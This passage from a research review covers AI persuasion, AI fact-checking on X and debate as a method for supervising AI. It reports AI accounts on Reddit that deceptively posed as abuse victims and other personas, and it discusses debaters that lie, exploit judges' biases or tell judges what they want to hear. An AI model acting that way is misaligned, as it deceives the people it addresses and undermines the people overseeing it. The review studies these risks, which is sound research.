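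These are reactions to a description, and it is easy to say that you will avoid a campaign. People seem fairly patient when they actually talk with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee and let them stop after two exchanges with an AI that was trying to change their political views, but participants stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, people rated the AI from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative). An AI that argued against their theory averaged 0.41, which was lower than the 0.83 for one that argued for it but still on the collaborative side of the scale.

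Arguing with an AI does not seem to put people off later surveys more than arguing with a human does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people who had talked about politics with an AI were about as likely to respond to a follow-up survey months later as those who had talked with a human. But the follow-up only asked them to answer questions, so it doesn't show whether they would have been as willing to have another argument.

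In the HPV trial and the experiment run after the Trump shooting, more people dropped out when they had to talk with an AI than when they had to read a leaflet or a list of facts. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political bias made people less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again. All these experiments used people who had agreed to take a survey, so the results provide little evidence about people who are already tired of being corrected.

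### What happens when the rebuttals keep coming?

Exhaustion should build up with repetition, but researchers have hardly tested repeated AI rebuttals. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that few studies follow people over time. Most of those follow up on a single conversation instead of giving people another one.

In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had Italian adults talk with one of four AI models once a week for four weeks about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments. After each session, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments. These ratings could show whether conviction fell from week to week, but the paper only describes the data and does not report this. A fall would also be hard to interpret, because no comparison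 group talked with an AI that didn't criticise them.

Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations. This dropout is weak evidence of fatigue with the AI's arguments, because most of those who left had barely begun. Those who finished account for 3,256 of the 5,214 recorded conversations, which leaves an average of about one for each person who did not finish. The sessions were also hard work whatever the AI said. Each required ten messages, the first at least 50 words long, and a written comment of another 50 words at the end.

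Within a single conversation, people do become harder to persuade. In the debates studied by Jiang and colleagues, both people and chatbots changed their positions less as the conversation went on, and from the 21st turn they mostly kept the same position. People may have grown tired, or they may have settled on a view after hearing the best arguments.

A friendlier AI may not keep people listening for long. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people who used AI for a month. They initially liked an AI designed to build a relationship with them, but its appeal faded with repeated use. Emotional conversations, which people at first liked better than political ones, also became less appealing. The study did not test rebuttals, so it is only weak evidence of how people would respond to a friendly AI that keeps challenging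 their views.

No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear few or many AI rebuttals over several weeks and then let them choose whether to hear another. A good experiment would also ask participants about true claims each time and include a control group that spent as long talking with an AI that did not argue. The idea that a steady supply of AI rebuttals wears people out is plausible but untested.

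In *Just the Facts*, believers who said they had already heard many counterarguments were no harder to persuade, which is some indirect evidence against exhaustion. But they were reporting from memory, and probably few of those earlier arguments came from an AI that could answer every reply.

### Is it rational to stop listening?

Refusing to listen may be a sensible defence. Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, argues this from experience. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped switching sides only after reading other fringe historians, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided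 to trust professors of archaeology.

The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. On a subject I know little about, a skilled arguer can make a false claim sound as convincing as a true one.
2. If so, my being convinced is no evidence that the claim is true.
3. I should therefore ignore such arguments and keep the view I started with.

The second step follows from Bayes' rule, because the likelihood ratio is 1 if I would be equally convinced whether the argument was right or wrong. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and reserves this policy for fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks people who are easier to persuade should use it more widely, and calls it a "useful social safety valve" because it stops clever people from talking others into extremism or quack medicine.

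#### Are false arguments really as convincing?

The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only if truth makes no difference to how convincing an argument sounds. Suppose a skilled arguer convinces me 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The ratio is then 1.5, so if I thought a claim was 20% likely, I should now think it is 27% likely. I should give the argument some weight but still not accept the claim. Small updates like this add up if the arguments are independent, though ten arguments from one speaker usually aren't.

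AI can bring the ratio closer to 1, and for far more people. Alexander's example depended on a gifted crank who had spent years on a theory, but anyone can now ask an AI to argue for almost anything. GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them when it was free to invent evidence, but not when it had to be accurate. So the weight a listener should give a convincing argument depends partly on whether the arguer is free to make things up, and the listener often can't tell.

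#### Is being convinced the only evidence?

An argument can have value as evidence even if the feeling of conviction it produces has none. Listeners can look up a quotation, repeat a calculation or ask an expert whether a document exists. They can also compare arguments. Alexander could not assess any one of his fringe historians' books, but he correctly reasoned that the historians could not all be right.

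An AI that argues either side equally well makes such comparisons much easier, because a person can ask it for the best case against a claim it has just defended. Any difference in how strong the two cases are should then come from the evidence rather than the speaker's skill. Velikovsky's readers could not assume this, since he may have been a better writer than his critics. But the comparison helps only if the AI is honest and the listener can recognise the stronger case. If the AI invents evidence for both sides, the listener may end up as unsure which side to believe as Alexander was after his third round of rebuttals.

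#### Should people keep the view they started with?

Ignoring arguments protects whatever a person already believes, including their mistakes. Alexander acknowledges this, noting that in some circles it sounds weird to say astrology doesn't work. Someone raised among people who think the moon landing was faked could use the same policy to dismiss every photograph and rock sample. Alexander also says that only people who never learned to ignore arguments can discover that a basic, widely held belief is wrong.

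His solution was to defer to experts, which is different from keeping his first opinion, since Velikovsky had already changed it. Deferring works well if people can identify the experts. But people can also be argued out of trusting the right ones, and an AI can argue against archaeologists as readily as for Velikovsky. To guard against clever arguments, people have to decide whom to trust before hearing them, or judge by something other than eloquence, such as whether a source's past predictions came true.

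## AI rebuttals outside the laboratory

Most of the experiments described so far paid people to read a rebuttal or argue with an AI. Outside an experiment, people have to come across a rebuttal or ask for one, then choose to read it. Researchers can observe this on X, formerly Twitter, where anyone can reply to a post, tag the platform's AI assistant, Grok, and ask whether the post is true. Grok usually answers in public within seconds.

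### Asking Grok

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected every English-language fact-checking request that X users made to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI assistant, between February and September 2025. They found 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Most were about politics, economics and current events.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research using professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people found the same difference, so political bias in the bots probably does not explain all of it.

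Renault and colleagues compared the bots' verdicts on a sample of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, rather than through X, did not do significantly worse than the fact-checkers. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite figures that seem to come from another version of the study, with 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from posts that are hard for anyone to classify.

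When both bots rated the same post, one called it true and the other called it false 13.6% of the time. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that, in the first version of the study, the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that X's volunteer fact-checkers had labelled misleading. Glauser also mentions errors about breaking news, such as Grok wrongly blaming a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash.

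Renault and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to test whether AI fact-checks change beliefs. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

The two parties can respond differently without their beliefs moving apart, because one side may have moved less than the other. DiGiuseppe and Robison found this pattern when they told people that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party. Another experiment, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), found that a chatbot's perceived politics did not affect how well it reduced trust in false headlines. Grok may be unusual because many Americans associate it with Elon Musk, whose company built it.

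People who distrust Grok can ask a different bot about a post, but the person who wrote the post can't choose which bot others ask. If a Republican asks Grok about a Democrat's post, the Democrat receives a public rebuttal from a source the Republican chose.

### What people ask about, and who sees the answer

Roughly half of the posts that people question may be true. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of fact-checking requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok rated 19,042 of the posts true or false, and 51.4% of those were rated true. These are Grok's judgements, but Perplexity agreed with about four in five of Grok's judgements in a smaller sample.

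Some people worry that constant fact-checking makes people doubt everything. Most fact-checking systems can only lower belief, because they deal almost entirely with falsehoods, but an assistant that confirms accurate claims can also reassure people who doubt them. The ChatGPT 3.5 fact-checks that DeVerna and colleagues tested rarely confirmed accurate claims, which was a large part of why they failed to help. Grok's answers are still hard to check, because only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

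Few people see Grok's replies on X. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, found that Grok replied to 62% of the posts that tagged it, and that half of its replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first months on X. They found that the replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked, and that 76.8% of users had called on Grok only once.

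Mei and colleagues found that people use Grok to settle a dispute or to support their side of one, not just to get information, and that fact-checking requests are more common deep in a conversation. Someone who wants support for their side may ignore an unwelcome answer, which is harder for participants in a debunking dialogue to do.

### Fact-checks that everyone can see

X also has a fact-checking system called Community Notes. Volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. It never displays notes saying that a post is accurate.

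Everyone who opens a post can see a displayed note, but few posts get one. Of the 29,294 posts that Wack and Warren compared with the Community Notes records, 15.6% had any note and 3.3% had a displayed one. Grok had answered about 30 questions for every post with a displayed note.

Grok may be replacing Community Notes rather than adding to them. In a working paper described by the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project Community Notes activity over the next three. The numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Other changes at X could have caused the shortfall, but if Grok did, it has replaced some rebuttals that a post's whole audience can see with many more that hardly anyone reads.

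AI can also write the notes. X began allowing this in September 2025, and by January 2026 AI writers produced about 18% of the notes rated helpful, according to Indicator. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI writer that searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether there was enough to justify a note, and then wrote one. From November 2025 to January 2026 it published 1,614 notes, all labelled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts:

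| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed under the post | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rejected as unhelpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness score, using only people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

X displayed fewer of the AI notes, but this is a poor guide to their quality. AI writers could not start on a post until enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. X's formula pulls a note's score toward zero when it has few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. With these scores, the difference in how many notes X would have displayed was too small to distinguish from chance.

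Individual ratings followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Raters said the AI notes used more neutral language and better sources. The AI notes' advantage was largest on topics with established authorities to cite, such as health and conspiracy theories, and they had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

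Li and Bakker did not measure whether the notes changed anyone's mind. The raters were volunteers who had signed up to judge fact-checks, and they can find a note fair and well sourced even if it does not persuade the people who liked the original post.

### What corrected people do next

Displaying a note on a post reduces how often people share it and makes its author more likely to delete it, but does not seem to make the author more careful afterwards. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. They compared changes in posting between users whose posts had a displayed note and users with similar posts whose notes X never displayed.

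After their first correction, authors posted 0.1% less than they otherwise would have (confidence interval from 2.7% less to 2.6% more). The estimated number of misleading posts, as classified by a GPT model, rose by 3.8% (from 0.7% fewer to 8.4% more). This is stronger evidence than a failure to find an effect, because the interval leaves almost no room for a decrease in misleading posts, but it covers only the four days after the correction.

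The quarter of authors who had posted the most misleading material before the correction posted 10.2% more overall after it. This could be a behavioural backfire effect, and it remained significant after an adjustment for the 14 characteristics the researchers had examined. The evidence that these authors also posted more misleading material is weaker. The estimated increase was 8.3%, but it was no longer significant after a similar adjustment. Misleading posts also did not become a larger share of what they wrote, so they may simply have become more active.

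The researchers did not randomly assign displayed notes to posts, so something else happening at the same time could explain the increase. For example, unusual attention to a post might have encouraged its author to write more. Chuai and colleagues do cite a field experiment on X in which people who had shared false political news received a direct correction. Afterwards, these people reposted material that was lower in quality, more partisan and more toxic, though their original posts did not change.

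The notes in this study date from October 2022 to June 2024, when people wrote all of them, so the study does not show how authors respond to being corrected by an AI. Authors might get less angry at an AI because they would have no human opponent to resent.

*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) offers some evidence that people who call on Grok to dispute a false claim are attacked less often than those who write their own correction. Caramancion collected 100 replies disputing false claims about topics such as vaccines, elections and climate change. Half were in the user's own words, and half called on Grok. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own correction (72%) had received a personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who used Grok.

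This difference is large enough to be suspicious. People who call on Grok may already be more polite, or may choose calmer conversations. Caramancion counted the question "Is this true?" as a correction if it appeared in the right context, and a question gives others less to attack than a flat contradiction. He also included only corrections that had received at least one reply. A person's own correction met that condition only if someone reacted to it, but a request to Grok might have met it through Grok's automatic answer alone. Angry users may also have insulted Grok's answer instead of the person who asked for it, and he would not have counted those insults as attacks on the person. The result is suggestive, but a proper test would randomly assign people to write a correction themselves or have Grok write it.

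### Rebuttals among other people's opinions

On social media, an AI's message appears beside those of other people, who may disagree with it. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, recreated this on a small scale with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how far they believed a true or false political statement on a five-point scale, and could change their rating after reading messages from others. Some read messages from three other participants. The rest read messages from two participants and a bot, which drew on news articles and adapted its style and sources to the reader.

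People who saw the bot's message moved 0.35 points toward the truth on average, compared with 0.10 points for those who saw only other participants' messages. So an AI rebuttal can work as one short message among several, even without a conversation. But the researchers told the bot whether each statement was true, whereas Grok has to determine that itself. They also did not test a bot that sent everyone the same message, so the experiment cannot show whether personalisation helped.

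Participants then chose whom to follow in the next round. When the bot was present, 70.2% followed it at least once, and participants also seemed to follow people with more accurate beliefs. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4, the people they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the group without a bot.

The way the researchers calculated these averages may have created part of that gap. They left the bot out of the average for anyone who followed it, and left out the most accurate person followed for everyone else. Dropping the most accurate of three people makes the average worse. If beliefs were spread evenly over the five-point scale, the average would rise from 2.0 to 2.6 even if nobody had chosen carefully whom to follow. The finding that the bot improved people's networks is therefore much less secure than the finding that it improved their beliefs.

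### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They secretly ran accounts that posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reports that the accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. OpenAI had run a safer test, in which contractors rated arguments that GPT-4o wrote in reply to similar posts, and GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile.

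Critics condemned the experiment because the forum's users had not agreed to take part and the AI posted under false identities. In different comments, it wrote as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Users who came to discuss painful subjects with other people were reading made-up personal accounts. The researchers scrapped the study after the backlash.

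Linch agrees that the study was unethical but thinks the deception makes it more realistic, since people who want to use AI to manipulate others will also lie. This is a fair point about manipulation, but the deception makes the result less informative about rebuttals. Readers can't check a stranger's claim to be a crime victim the way they can look up a fact. The AI may have succeeded because of its arguments, its invented experiences or both.

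The forum is also unusual because its users volunteer, unpaid, to hear the other side. The experiment therefore suggests that AI can persuade people who want to be challenged, but it provides little evidence about people who don't. The ranking is also less impressive than it sounds if many of the forum's ordinary users put little effort into their replies.

### Do the effects carry over?

Several writers doubt that AI's success in paid experiments means much for public opinion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is the easy part, getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the price of reaching people is included. AI text costs almost nothing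 to produce, but campaigns still have to pay to reach voters, so the saving is modest.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. It also predicts that AI will matter more in other ways, such as helping groups with few resources produce material and letting governments that control AI development build their preferred account of events into the technology.

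Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign propaganda campaigns that used its models, in which none of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

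#### A worked example

The effect of a rebuttal on a whole population depends on how many people read it:

average effect on everyone = share who read it × average effect on those who read it

If a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply, it hears from 17,000 people. If a conversation then moves each of them by 10 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the average Simon gives for laboratory studies, average opinion among the million moves by 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 15% of the AI's effect on policy opinions remained after five to ten months. If the same share remained here, the 0.17-point shift would shrink to about 0.03 points.

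The same sum works for fact-checks. Suppose 10,000 people see a misleading post:

| Rebuttal | Share who read it | Effect on readers | Average effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory conversation | 100% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Text messages from a campaign's chatbot | 1.7% | 10 points | 0.17 points |
| Grok's reply, with 20 views | 0.2% | 10 points | 0.02 points |
| Community Note under the post | 30% | 5 points | 1.5 points |

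The table shows why a weaker rebuttal in a prominent place can do more good than a better one that few people see. Even if only 3.3% of disputed posts had a Community Note like the one in the table, the average effect over all disputed posts would be about 0.05 points, more than twice that of Grok's replies. However, the figures for the Community Note are invented, and a single reply from Grok may well move people by less than 10 points.

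The calculation also assumes that people who read a rebuttal in daily life respond like paid study participants. Voters who reply to a campaign's text message may already support the campaign, which would leave less room for persuasion. Someone who asks Grok whether a post is true may be more open to an answer than a participant who has just named a conspiracy theory they believe.

#### How strong is the case for doubt?

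The low response to the campaign's chatbot is good evidence that attention is scarce, and it agrees with Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's finding that many people do not want to talk with *anyone* from the other side. The election results are weaker evidence. Most of the money went to advertisements, which cannot answer a voter's objections as a chatbot can, and nobody can tell from the results alone whether the Republicans would have done worse without them. OpenAI could report only the propaganda campaigns it had caught, and those used models from 2024 or earlier.

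An effect of the size in the example, 0.17 points, would also be too small to see in an election result, given a polling error of four points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about half a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. But if one in ten of the 17,000 people who replied changed their vote, those 1,700 votes could decide a very close race.

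These doubts apply mainly to AI that has to reach people who haven't asked for it. The users who sent 1.67 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity were already looking for an answer. An AI that people already consult could therefore have a much larger effect, good or bad, than a campaign's chatbot. If 30% of voters asked an assistant about an election issue and its answers moved them by 5 points in the same direction, average opinion would move by 1.5 points, nearly nine times as much as in the campaign example.

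Researchers could test whether AI rebuttals change minds outside the laboratory by randomly offering some people an AI fact-checker for several months and then surveying everyone, including those who never used it. Counting only the users would give the rebuttals the same advantage they have in the laboratory, where everyone reads them.

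## Debate between AI systems as a way to supervise AI

People who supervise AI read arguments as part of the job, whereas a rebuttal on social media has to compete for readers. Developers train AI systems partly by having people or other AI systems rate their answers, then making highly rated kinds of answer more common. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If an AI knows much more than its raters, training may reward answers that sound right but are wrong.

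*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed supervising AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judges which one gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning. Neither is assigned a side, and both may give the same answer.

In one example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither the problem nor the solution, but can assess each one when a debater raises it.

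### Why honesty is supposed to win

The argument for debate has two premises and a conclusion:

- **A lie is harder to defend than to expose.** A false answer has a flaw somewhere, and an equally capable opponent can find it.
- **The judge can follow the exposure.** Someone who could not have found the flaw can still recognise it when a debater points to it.
- **So winning rewards honesty.** A liar loses to an opponent who exposes the lie, and a system trained to win should learn to tell the truth.

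Both premises hold in a simple arithmetic example. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. The judge cannot count them all, but can ask Alice how many lie below 500,000 and how many above. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is false. Bob says which one, Alice splits that range in half again, and they continue. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge can catch the error with a little addition and one check of whether that number is prime.

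Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick, reliable checks can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes questions such as who would win a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A judge who sees one proposed answer and no opponent can settle only questions in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies them. But in this theory, the honest debater might need an impossibly long computation to show that it was right. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a liar who can use far more.

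Real judges make mistakes, and most questions do not split as neatly as a count of primes. Irving and colleagues treat the first premise as a claim to test, and they worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear. Their small experiment used an image-recognition program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, so the dishonest one could mislead only through its choice of pixels. It also had to name its false digit in advance, and when it was free to change its answer during the debate, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%.

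### What the persuasion experiments test

Experiments in which one AI argues with one person are relevant to only part of this argument. GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them, which shows that people often miss falsehoods that nobody points out. Debate is meant to solve that problem, so this result is not evidence against debate.

In a closer test of debate, a second AI corrected people whom the first had misled, but the second AI had the last word and was helped by a warning. In a debate, the dishonest AI can reply and accuse the honest one of lying. To test whether a judge can follow one debater's exposure of the other's lies, researchers have to let both sides argue without telling the judge which is right.

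Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether lying is harder for the debater. Because an AI assigned a false answer may believe it, and so not be lying, they asked four AI models for their own views on 145 mostly moral questions, then had each model argue both for and against its view. An AI judge sided with the models more often when they argued for what they had said they believed, which fits the premise that lying is a handicap. However, when another AI compared single arguments without knowing who had written them, it rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant.

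The judge's own opinions could explain the first result. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. If AI models tend to share opinions, a debater defending its own view is often defending what the judge already thinks. When the models read a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they tended to pick the side that suited the judge, so letting an AI choose its side does not ensure that it argues for what it believes.

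### Early experiments

In the first experiments with human debaters, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns about reading passages did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Results improved when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), such debates between people helped judges more than consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Debates between GPT-4 models did not help. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters, and human judges who could not see the passage reached up to 88% accuracy.

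A debater who can quote a text hidden from the judge gives the judge new evidence, which is useful even if the rebuttals are poor. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also see the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models as judges and included maths, coding and logic tasks in which the debaters had no hidden information. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

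### People with strong views about COVID-19

Two later studies tested the worry that people believe what they want to hear. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. They answered before and after three rounds with either one GPT-4o adviser (a consultancy) or two (a debate), and could question the advisers. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The consultant argued for the right answer in about half of the consultancies.

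| | Accuracy before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% | −7.4 |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

Debate improved accuracy by almost the same amount among mainstream and sceptical judges, much like the parallel updating found in experiments on political evidence. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The difference among sceptical judges was 4.7 points and not statistically significant, because consultancy had also improved their accuracy.

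The consultancy results show what a single persuasive AI does to people who start out right or wrong:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

Consultants arguing for the right answer persuaded 74.7% of the judges who had started out wrong (62 judges), while those arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 50.7% of the judges who had started out right (71 judges). This apparent advantage for the truth produced no overall gain because more judges had started out right.

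Part of the apparent advantage may also come from how firmly judges held their answers. When the consultant agreed with them, 18.9% of mistaken judges still changed their minds, compared with 10.4% of correct ones. This suggests that mistaken judges were less sure to begin with, and so easier to sway in any direction.

Debate helped mainstream judges mainly by keeping them from abandoning correct answers. They switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, where a second debater opposed the one arguing for the wrong answer, and in 22.9% of consultancies, where a single adviser argued unopposed. They switched from wrong to right in roughly 15.5% of sessions with either method, so debate corrected no more of their mistakes than consultancy did, even though the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

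Debate also improved calibration. The average squared gap between judges' confidence and the truth was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50%" would give 0.25, which is slightly worse than the judges' result after debates and clearly better than their result after consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues did not test whether the rebuttals themselves mattered or whether it was enough for the judge to see both cases. The right answer always has an advocate in a debate, but only about half the time in a consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separated the effect of rebuttals from that of seeing both cases by having two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge was almost as accurate as after a real debate. Either the AI debaters were poor at rebutting each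 other or the judge gained little from their rebuttals.

### Starting from a false belief

In the second study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They arranged for about half the participants to hold a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

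With debate, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Another group's final question was about a different aspect of the same topic, to test whether people had revised their broader belief. This group answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so 57.6% is still close to chance. Of the 92 judges, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it, and the 95% confidence interval around the final figure runs from about 47% to 68%. Because the judges began below chance, accuracy would have risen by almost nine of the 16 points if the debate had merely confused them into guessing.

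The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain, because the consultancy group began ten points higher and had less room to improve. Debate led in final accuracy by about 9 points, with a rough confidence interval from −6 to 24. The result supports Rahman and colleagues' finding that debate helps people, but it is weaker evidence that it helps more than a single adviser does.

#### Is slightly better than chance enough?

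A judge who is right 57.6% of the time would be a poor guide to any one question, but might be accurate enough for training, which averages over many verdicts. If honest answers win 57.6% of debates, the random errors cancel out and honest answers will receive more reward than false ones in the long run.

Judges' systematic errors do not cancel out, and training an AI to win debates rewards it for finding them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers changed how one side presented its case but not the evidence in the story. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not its suspect was guilty.

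If only the false side used such presentation, an effect of that size would reduce the honest side's share of wins in the example from 57.6% to 49%, and training would begin to favour lying. An honest debater could offset this by presenting its case in the same way, but debaters would then be competing partly on presentation.

The number probably overstates how much a typical change in presentation matters, because Liu and colleagues kept only versions that had already swayed at least one AI judge. But they did not train the debaters to exploit people's errors, and debaters trained to do so might have larger effects. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side with the altered presentation, and those who did were less likely to choose it.

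Judges in this study were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order could explain the gap, but the study used only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier. In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, an AI judge favoured whichever debater spoke second.

### More than one judge

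A developer does not have to rely on one person. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote, and the mathematics is encouraging if judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose each judge is right with probability *p*. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each judge independently has a 57.6% chance of being right, a majority vote of three judges is right 61% of the time. Accuracy rises to 66% with seven judges and about 94% with 101. But if each judge is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy, and if all the judges make the same mistakes, adding more doesn't help.

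Carro and colleagues found gains of roughly the expected size when they combined people's individual verdicts into group votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate in small groups (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it). It rose from 54.3% to 57.1% when people discussed the debate with two AI models, but that could be chance.

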